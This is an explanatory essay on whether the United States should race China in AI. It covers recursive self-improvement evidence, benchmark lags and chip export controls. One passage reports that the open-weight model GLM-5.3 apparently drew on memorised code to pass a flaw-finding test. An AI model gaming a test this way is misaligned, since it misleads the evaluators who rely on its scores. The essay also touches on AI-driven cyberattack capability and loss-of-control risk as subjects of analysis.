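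He thinks inspection is affordable. About 99 per cent of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare, and the initial equipment would cost less than ten billion dollars. He expects that a secret project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. But a secret project could also copy every published advance, and would then need only a modest improvement to get ahead.

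Even with the slowdown, the economy in the scenario roughly doubles each year, and by 2036–37 only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs. Semafor reported criticism from people who want faster AI development and reject the idea that superintelligence will inevitably destroy humanity. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo said. The authors put the chance that governments will adopt the plan, or something like it, at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if they do, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

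Supporters of racing can use these figures. If a deal has at most a one in five chance, the United States needs a policy for the likelier case of no deal, in which holding back alone could leave it exposed. That is more or less Amodei's reason for wanting breathing room. Kokotajlo replies that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Like ChinaTalk, he expects a slower American frontier to slow the Chinese followers too, so the United States would give up less by going first, though it would still give up something.

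### If there is no prize

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who both study military technology, make the adoption case in *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (Foreign Affairs, 2025). They argue that by chasing superintelligence, the United States risks falling behind in the contest that matters, over who makes the best use of AI. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, is similarly sceptical in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that either country can win outright. Writing in Lawfare in May 2026, the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson argued for putting adoption first. Alvin Graylin, a former technology executive, also argues for this and wants the two countries to cooperate.

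The argument rests on the history of general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which change most industries, but only as people learn to use them. American factories had electric motors in the 1880s, but most of the productivity gain came in the 1920s, after owners rebuilt their plants around the motors. The countries that gain most from such technologies need not be the ones that invent them.

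An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that American models save workers 30 per cent of their time on the tasks where they use them, and Chinese models only 24 per cent. If Americans use AI for a tenth of their work and the Chinese for a fifth, AI saves 3 per cent of all working time in the United States and 4.8 per cent in China, so China gains more despite having worse models. To overtake it, the United States could build a model that saves more than 48 per cent, or it could get people to use the present one for a little over 16 per cent of their work, which looks easier.

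The same reasoning applies to armed forces. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, two scholars of technology and international politics who studied earlier general-purpose technologies. Ding and Dafoe think it rather unlikely that a country could quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. Military strength would still depend mainly on having large numbers of the weapons that matter, such as drones.

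Advocates of adoption would therefore have Washington spend its money and attention on getting hospitals, factories, government offices and military units to use AI well, by training people, changing the rules for buying software, and making data and electricity available. These advocates have no particular reason to slow the development of frontier models. If the next model is only a better tool, companies can develop it as fast as they like, and the government need not organise a crash programme to help them.

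Supporters of racing have two good replies. First, frontier models and adoption reinforce each other, because customers want the best models and their payments fund the next ones. Second, a six-month lead can matter in security even if AI never becomes superintelligent, as the Firefox repairs described earlier suggest.

The other reply is that AI, unlike electricity, can increasingly do research on itself, and slow adoption by hospitals or armies would do little to hold back that research. Kokotajlo complains that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when it would be safer to start with other people's. Horowitz and Kahn also wrote a year before Amodei reported much faster progress from AI that helps to build its successors. That change is a reason to take superintelligence more seriously than they did, though it doesn't show that a lead in it would be decisive.

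Advocates of adoption can still make the weaker claim that adoption brings benefits whether or not superintelligence arrives, while a crash programme does so mainly if it arrives. That is enough to reject a policy that neglects adoption, but not a modest effort to stay ahead, because a small chance of a very large loss can justify some precautions.

### Where the two cases collide

A lead of several months could be worth having for cyberdefence, or to give researchers time, even if it didn't let its holder dominate anyone. Combining the two cases against racing overlooks this possibility. The combined argument is that if superintelligence is decisive, racing for it is too dangerous, and if it isn't, racing is pointless. Katzke and Futerman come close to this argument, since they think gradual progress would probably not give anyone a decisive advantage.

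Doubts about whether a lead would be decisive also weaken part of the argument that racing is dangerous. The less Beijing believes that superintelligence would be decisive, the less reason it has to attack an American project. These doubts do less to reduce worries about loss of control, because an AI system could do enormous damage without giving any government an advantage.

The policies also conflict. Wide adoption needs many more data centres, which would make any later burst of self-improvement faster. It also builds advanced AI into the economy and the armed forces, which makes arms control harder by Vaynman and Volpe's test. If the United States pursued wide adoption for ten years and superintelligence then turned out to be possible, the technology would be much harder to restrain.

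Slowing AI development need not slow adoption as much. Kokotajlo thinks that AI frozen at its present level would still bring changes on the scale of the internet over 20 years, so most businesses would have plenty to do before they needed a better model. One of his interim proposals, which would suit both camps, would require companies to use, for example, 80 per cent of their computing power to serve customers and no more than 20 per cent for research and development. Customers would get more capacity while the frontier advanced more slowly. Supporters of racing would object that the rule gives up part of the American lead, and their objection is stronger if China can keep advancing without American models to learn from.

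## Does AI progress compound or level off?

Whether a small head start grows or fades depends largely on whether AI progress speeds up further AI progress. Economists and philosophers have worked out what that would require, and in 2026 outsiders got some evidence of how close it is to happening.

### When the loop sustains itself

Better software lets a company get more out of the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 new methods had cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of about 700.

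Suppose AI did all the research. If its software became twice as efficient, the same chips could run twice as many AI researchers, doubling research effort. Progress would keep speeding up only if each doubling of effort more than doubled the software's efficiency. If each doubling of effort yields 1.2 doublings of efficiency, the first round makes the software 2.3 times as efficient, which allows 2.3 times as much effort, and the next two rounds improve the software by factors of 2.7 and 3.3. If each doubling of effort yields only 0.7 doublings of efficiency, successive rounds improve the software by factors of 1.6, 1.4 and 1.3, and the gains fade unless people keep adding chips and staff.

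At present AI does only part of the research, so Cunningham and colleagues split the feedback loop into three links. More capable AI adds to research effort, more effort improves the software, and better software makes the AI more capable. They express each link as the percentage change in the effect that follows from a 1 per cent change in the cause, then multiply the three figures. If the product is above 1, progress would keep accelerating even if nobody added people or computing power, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration.

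According to a 2026 note for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any help that AI gives to AI research, and others only for AI that builds its successors alone. Even fully automating AI research would not guarantee acceleration, because good ideas could become harder to find faster than the supply of automated researchers grows. The mathematician I. J. Good was therefore too certain when he wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion.

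The feedback loop could also include hardware. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research group Forethought describe three versions. AI could improve only its own software, improve both software and chip design, or improve both and expand the industry that makes the chips. An explosion in software alone could happen inside one company and would tend to concentrate power there. One that needed factories would start more slowly and spread across many countries and industries. The software version would therefore do most to turn a small head start into a large one. A slower loop already exists, since better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips.

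### What could slow it down

Ideas usually get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has needed an ever larger research effort. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in the least time, contestants have made training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each 1 per cent gain took people about 16 hours of work, and the contestants it interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that failed. METR then gave six AI models an already polished version of the program and up to $10,000 to spend. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the models made only small contributions.

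*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot soon clears the low branches, and after that the harvest depends on whoever can reach the high ones. A burst of AI-made improvements may therefore consist of easy gains that nobody had bothered to make.

Something similar can happen if AI speeds up only some of the work. Suppose that training a model takes two processes of equal cost and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further savings then depend mostly on the other process. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can get at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

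Chips could limit progress more than ideas do. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about a tenth of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models and the rest for experiments. If AI researchers can't do without experiments, a million of them would have to share the same machines. Attempts to measure how far extra researchers can replace extra computing power have been inconclusive. There is also evidence that new methods help large training runs more than small ones, by about 2.5 times a year compared with 1.5. If that is a fixed feature of the technology, software progress would slow whenever the supply of chips stopped growing. But the difference may instead arise because researchers have been designing methods for ever larger machines.

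Experiments and training runs also take time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord calls the time it takes to go once round the loop the generation time. In a 1985 toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, AI doubles the speed of computers in two years, the faster AI doubles it again in one year, the next doubling takes six months, and so on, so the speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord shows that capability can become infinite in finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. If every round takes at least a month, capability can grow faster than exponentially, but it stays finite at every date.

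Ord doubts that generation times can shrink that far. Rewriting the software around a model takes seconds, designing a better training process takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The quick loops improve only a small part of the whole and would soon run out of things to improve. He thinks growth could plausibly speed up as AI takes over the research, settle at a much faster but steady percentage rate, and finally flatten.

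Intelligence may have limits. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments and could not predict a chaotic system far ahead. Ord thinks progress might well stop long before reaching those limits, because silicon chips or neural networks can do no better or because there is too little training data on skills that people can't easily put into words. The philosopher David Thorstad also points to bottlenecks, physical limits and the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. In a 2025 article in *Philosophical Studies*, which Rendall and colleagues rank among the strongest sceptical work, he concludes that the evidence so far is much too thin for claims of such rapid growth.

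These are good reasons to expect a ceiling, but they don't show where it is. A ceiling a thousand times above today's AI would still let one country pull far ahead before its rival caught up. The two economists writing for METR considered most of these reasons, did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### One lead on three curves

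An invented example shows how much the shape of progress matters. Two countries follow the same path, one six months behind the other. The table gives the leader's capability divided by the follower's, where *t* is the time in years.

| Leader's capability | Year 1 | Year 2.5 | Year 2.9 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 1/(3 − *t*) | 1.25 | 2 | 6 | none |
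| 100/(1 + 99e^(−2*t*)) | 2.6 | 1.69 | 1.40 | 1.06 |

The leader is six months ahead of the follower in every row. If capability doubles every year, the leader stays 1.41 times as capable as the follower for as long as the doubling lasts. In the second row, the growth rate itself keeps rising, and the leader's capability advantage becomes enormous just before year 3, when the formula breaks down. In the third row, capability approaches a ceiling of 100, so the follower has almost caught up by year 4.

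After one year, capability has grown almost sevenfold on the path with a ceiling but by only half on the runaway path. Someone comparing the two at that point would probably misjudge which one will level off.

Ord points out that whether growth runs away depends on the whole curve, so nobody can confirm or exclude it from measurements over a limited period without assuming the curve's shape. He would still treat a loop strength above 1 as some evidence for an explosion and a strength below 1 as some evidence against. But near 1, small differences in strength can greatly change the outcome, and measurements of AI are rough.

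The ratios also depend on what one measures. Chess programs have gained rating points at a roughly steady rate. Each extra point multiplies the odds of beating a given opponent, so this steady gain in points is an exponential gain in odds. Saying that one country's AI is "twice as capable" means little without naming the ability and the scale.

A lead can be very valuable even without an intelligence explosion. Ord notes that a tenfold speed-up of research, with no change in the shape of the progress curve, would be enough to produce the decade of progress per year that Aschenbrenner assumes.

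### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of AI progress, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person. METR's first chart, from March 2025, showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months since 2019. More recent models have doubled it about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

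METR has struggled to find tasks that are hard enough for the best models. In January METR (2026) raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by February the best models had nearly saturated the enlarged set, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The longest tasks took people 16 hours, and METR gives no reliable estimates beyond that. It also lacks the capacity to test every new model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. So for much of 2026 the chart could not have shown whether progress at the frontier was speeding up or slowing down.

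On 20 November METR published a new version with more open-ended and much longer tasks. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, is a fair summary. Growth still looks exponential on tasks that a computer can check, such as coding. Models do worse on tasks that require judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so this weakness could hold back the loop even if the models write excellent code.

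METR's time-horizon scale is uneven. Fithian's *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) re-analyses results for 26 models on 228 tasks and finds that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are about equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. A straight line on METR's chart can hide a period in which models improved only a little.

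Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data released by OpenAI and Google that AI can manage only much shorter tasks in real research than on benchmarks. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations from METR's chart predicted. This is a serious objection to treating benchmark results as a forecast. The internal figures are also imperfect, because they depend on which tasks staff choose to give AI, and people tend to give better tools harder tasks. Naam reports slower growth but no plateau.

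The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. METR used Anthropic's own version of the index when investigating how much AI was speeding up the company's work.

### Is AI speeding up its own development?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, but that share does not measure how much faster the work went. That month Anthropic claimed only that the speed-up was "at least" 1.5 times, well short of showing a doubling. It raised the figure to about 1.7 in the documentation of a later model.

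METR's researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results for unreleased models. Their report of 5 November found that scores on Anthropic's index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That amounts to about two years of progress in one. METR was confident that a faster build-up of training compute was not the cause, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to the use of AI, though with great uncertainty.

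The result depends on the unreleased models. The newsletter writer Zvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and otherwise kept the same pace. Anyone comparing countries by their public models may therefore miss a recent change in pace.

METR itself lists several reasons for caution, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) sets out:

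- The true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.
- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement.
- Progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look better than it is.
- Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so readers have to trust METR's judgement.

The error could also run the other way, if automating more of the research speeds it up further.

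Anthropic's researchers still mostly use AI as an assistant, with people in charge. *When AI builds itself* describes the company's move from chatbots that supplied snippets of code to agents that write whole files. Anthropic's own tests suggest AI is also getting better at research decisions. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for models from 2025.

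OpenAI's researchers also rely on AI far more than they used to. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers, or their managers, think the agents are worth paying for, but the chart doesn't measure how much the agents speed up research.

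### How strong the loop is

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of whether the loop of AI speeding up AI research could sustain itself. They assume that research effort and software efficiency have each tripled every year, so each doubling of effort has roughly doubled efficiency. If machines did all the research, that would put AI progress on the borderline between compounding and leveling off. Machines don't yet do all of it, so the main unknown is how much research effort a better model adds.

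The researchers calculate that the loop could sustain itself only if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research effort by 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 per cent more productive. In a survey, Anthropic's staff said Claude made them four times as productive, which comes to 9 per cent a point when spread over the 16 points gained since February 2025. The loop was therefore too weak to sustain itself, and probably weaker still, since the researchers think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. They admit that the estimate is loose, and it combines the index score of one model with a survey about another.

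This is consistent with METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has almost doubled in speed, because a loop can speed up progress a good deal without being able to sustain itself. Suppose the loop has half the strength it needs to sustain itself. Each step forward then brings another half step, which brings a quarter step, and so on, so the total approaches two steps. Progress is twice as fast as it would be without feedback, but only while companies keep adding chips and staff to produce the original steps. With 9 per cent in place of 15, the loop has three fifths of the strength it needs, and the same sum gives a speed-up of 2.5 times. Both results lie within METR's range.

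The world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. At its present strength, the feedback loop in AI progress would slow if shortages of money or electricity, or local opposition to data centres, slowed that growth. American developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026 after local protests.

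The loop has probably become stronger. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 did far more for research than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and that the share of its research computing OpenAI devoted to coding agents grew a hundredfold in the six months to July. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. By the calculation above, reaching the loop's threshold would require a gain of about nine times over 16 points, and more for a model that scores higher, so the polls, if accurate, could put the loop near that threshold. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because making individuals faster does not make a whole company equally faster.

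Informed people reach very different conclusions. Zvi thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had little confidence in that conclusion because it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the investigation. Ord told the interviewer Wiblin in July that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, and he stressed the "probably".

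The evidence suggests that AI progress has not reached a plateau, at least on tasks that are easy to check, but nobody has shown an acceleration that would continue without more chips and people. Most of the charts show steady exponential growth, which doesn't settle whether progress will compound or level off. That growth could result from a weak feedback loop and heavy spending, or it could be the early part of a curve that will either keep accelerating or flatten.

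Better data would help show whether AI progress is compounding. Ord suggests that governments could require companies to report how long each round of training takes. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how much companies spend on experiments, and on AI researchers compared with human ones. A steady rise in the loop's measured strength would be better evidence of compounding than another year of rising scores. But the data that would help Washington judge whether a lead is compounding could also help a rival catch up. Anthropic defended its cuts to METR's report by saying the details might speed up other developers.

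## How long can a national lead last?

The United States is ahead of China both in the quality of its best models and in the compute that trains and runs them. A lead in models could disappear within months, while a lead in compute could last for years. A good model consists mostly of knowledge and a very large file of numbers, and both can spread quickly. Compute consists of chips, buildings and electricity, which a rival has to buy, rent, smuggle or make.

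### How a follower catches up

Rivals can learn the leader's ideas for free from published research. Open-weight models give away more, since another developer can start from the finished product. Open-weight releases currently do little to shrink the United States' lead over China, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. But they let Chinese laboratories build on each other's work, and they give anyone, including criminals, a model not far behind the best.

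Distillation works even when the leader keeps its weights secret, because the follower needs only the stronger model's answers. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic's Fable to improve its Kimi K3 model, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. But a follower can copy only the answers it gets. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for help with hacking, and The Decoder suggests this may be why Kimi K3 does well on general tests but much worse on cyberattacks. A leader could prevent rivals from distilling its best model by not giving anyone else access to it.

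Stealing a leading model's weights would immediately close the gap for that model. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), has 753 billion parameters, according to Mint's *Chinese startup claims it can match Mythos level performance*. At one byte each, that is about 750 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. The thief would still need chips to run the model and would not learn how to build the next one.

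A lab can learn about a rival's failed experiments by hiring the rival's engineers. Research papers seldom report these failures, and knowing which experiments to skip saves the lab time and compute.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

Most estimates of the lead compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. This is a fair stand-in for comparing China with the United States, though it leaves out unreleased models in both countries. The usual method is to take a new model from the follower, find the earliest leading model that did as well, and count the months between them.

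Epoch AI found in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed by an average of three months on its general index. In May 2026 it put the average since January at four months, or 8 points, about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Two government bodies run their own tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and then had the models attack simulated computer networks. The open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models from most of 2025.

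The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in the Commerce Department. In an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) treated models like students sitting an exam. Each model *i* has an ability *θ* and each question *j* a difficulty *δ*, and the chance of a correct answer is

*p* = 1/(1 + e^(*δⱼ* − *θᵢ*)).

CAISI estimates the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties together, gives five fields equal weight, and reports ability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek's model has an even chance of solving. DeepSeek's model scored closest to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

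CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matches that model with different American models for different skills. The newest estimate is in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch analysis from October 2026.

| Source and date | Model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models | General index | 3 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models | General index | 4 |
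| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields | 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Four fields | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 |

The choice of test accounts for much of the spread. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 model was two months behind the frontier, not eight. CAISI fixed its list of tests in advance and included some that nobody outside could have trained on. On a public mathematics test, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5, both too close to the maximum to show a large gap. On CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, they scored 42 and 80. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* similarly estimates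 from other data that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

Measuring the lag at the follower's release also gives its smallest value, because the lag grows until the follower's next release. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) calculated that GLM-5.2 had matched a closed model that was only 3.4 months old. If the next Chinese release took another three months, the best available Chinese model would by then be more than six months behind, even if neither country's pace of progress had changed.

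For about a year, most estimates of the lead have fallen between three and eight months, and it is neither clearly growing nor clearly disappearing. AISI found a narrowing gap in hacking, while Epoch's general figure rose slightly. The second premise of the case for racing is that the lead grows or at least lasts, and these figures give some support to the weaker claim that it lasts. A steady lead in months can still mean a widening gap in ability if progress speeds up.

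### Mythos Preview as a test case

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is one test of how long an advantage in cyberattack ability lasts. It was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. A later version completed a 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, in six of ten attempts, and broke into a simulated industrial control system in three of ten. AISI had recently estimated that AI models' cyber abilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview was well ahead of that trend.

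AISI recorded a similar jump in OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that same month, so Anthropic's lead over its American competitors was much shorter than the American lead over China.

Chinese claims to have caught up began in June. Zhipu said that GLM-5.2 was as good as Mythos on cybersecurity, and the security company Semgrep found that, with additional prompting, GLM-5.2 could match Mythos at finding bugs. But finding a bug is easier than building an attack that exploits it. On ExploitBench, a test built from real flaws in the Chrome browser, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21 per cent and Mythos Preview at 57 per cent.

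Kimi K3 came closer in July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model completed the 32-step network attack once in ten attempts, but on average stopped at step 17, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target program in ExploitBench's 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in about 20.

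Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in August. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that it built complete attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos "have now arrived". By that test, Mythos Preview's advantage lasted about four months.

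Other evidence makes the match look less complete. Barry's figure of six to seven months, counted back from August, would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from January or February, before Mythos Preview. In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had seen from an open-weight model. In a separate test of finding flaws planted in public code, GLM-5.3 drew on code it had memorised in about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular had seen closed models do this too, but it is a reason to distrust small differences on tests built from public software. China appears to have matched Mythos Preview at one important skill in about four months, but had probably not matched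 it across all skills by October. By then Anthropic had built a successor, Mythos 5.

#### What the interval bought

The companies with early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. One, in the OpenBSD operating system, was 27 years old, and Mozilla found 271 in an early version of its Firefox browser, according to Mint. The benefit of repairing these flaws lasts after the rival catches up.

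A flaw is only harmless once users have installed the fix, though. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October experiment in which researchers gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to Firefox users. For six Firefox releases, the model worked out the flaw from the fix and built a working attack for about $1,000. Defenders who use a lead to find bugs faster must also distribute the fixes faster, because a published fix can show attackers where the flaw is.

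This record covers only defence. An intelligence agency that used a better model to break into Chinese networks would not announce it, so nobody outside government can say how useful the interval was for attacks. The interval also gave Chinese companies a reason to hurry. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security firm 360, said that a weapon of this kind "can't remain solely in American hands".

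### The lead in compute

Colin Kahl, in *The Myth of the AI Race*, estimates that American firms control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms about 10 per cent. If compute in both countries doubles every seven months, as the world total has since 2022, China would need about 20 months to reach the amount the United States has now. That lag is several times the measured American lead in models.

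Several things could explain the difference. Chinese laboratories save compute by copying methods that already work. American compute is divided among rival companies, which also use much of it to serve customers, so no single laboratory has seven times what its Chinese competitor has. Some Chinese developers also use chips that they do not own, or that Washington does not want them to have. *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* (Singh, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that chips rented in other countries could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. If Kahl's 10 per cent counts only chips that Chinese firms own, and rented chips provide a quarter of what they use, including the rented chips would raise the figure to about 13 per cent.

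#### Controls on chips

The Commerce Department has tried to preserve the gap since 2022, with several changes of direction:

- In October 2022 it restricted Chinese purchases of advanced chips and supercomputer parts. A year later it added weaker chips and more types of chipmaking equipment, and required licences for sales to more countries, to stop Chinese buyers using them as intermediaries.
- In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which introduced worldwide licensing for advanced chips and for the weights of advanced models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.
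- In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200, then its second most powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers.
- On 16 November 2026 the department issued a rule on remote access to chips in foreign data centres and formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

Renting had been an obvious gap for years. In January 2025, guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* said Malaysia was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of it was for ByteDance and other Chinese companies.

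The November rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The rule can also cover machines already in place if their owner begins renting them to Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Most purchases by Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials see a high risk of smuggling, now need licences.

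Under the rule, the department will consider applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). The threshold applies to one data centre or to several linked ones, so a Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from many unconnected sites. That would be adequate for serving customers but poorly suited to training a very large model.

#### Do controls lengthen the lead?

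Supporters of export controls argue that chips are the part of the lead that a government can most easily withhold. A laboratory short of compute runs fewer experiments, trains smaller models and serves fewer customers. Reading published research or distilling a rival's models doesn't give it more chips.

Opponents reply that export controls guarantee Chinese chipmakers a market, because a Chinese company that cannot buy from Nvidia will buy from Huawei, whose sales then pay for better chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, argued that selling more chips in China would benefit the United States by bringing in money for American research and keeping Chinese developers used to American technology. Kahl warns that these sales would also give China enough compute to spread cheap, slightly less advanced AI around the world and into its own factories.

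Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which export controls bar them from buying. Singh reports the claim without confirming it. If it is true, the controls are leaking badly, and tighter enforcement might lengthen the lead. It would also suggest that Chinese chips are not yet good enough to replace Nvidia's at the frontier, four years after the controls began.

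Both arguments may be right over different periods. A chip shortage hurts China as soon as it begins, while a new chip industry takes years to build, and the restrictions on chipmaking equipment are meant to make it take longer. Controls therefore appeal most to people who expect the decisive years to come soon, while those who expect a contest lasting decades have more reason to worry about Huawei. No one can measure how much of China's investment in chips the controls caused, because its government would have wanted a domestic supply anyway.

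China can also retaliate. Its Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January, and Beijing suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States only until late November. If the ban returns, efforts to keep the lead will hurt American industry.

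### What a few months are worth

In the compounding case, several of China's routes to catching up would narrow. A company whose AI was rapidly improving itself would have good reason to keep its newest model and the research behind it private, so Chinese laboratories would have less to copy. AI systems that do research also need chips, so a country with seven times the compute could run far more of them. A six-month lead might then grow to a year or more, and each month would be worth more than it is today. But theft would also become more valuable, and a stolen copy of the self-improving system could erase the whole lead if the thief had the chips to run it. Securing the model weights may therefore matter more than extending the lead by another two months.

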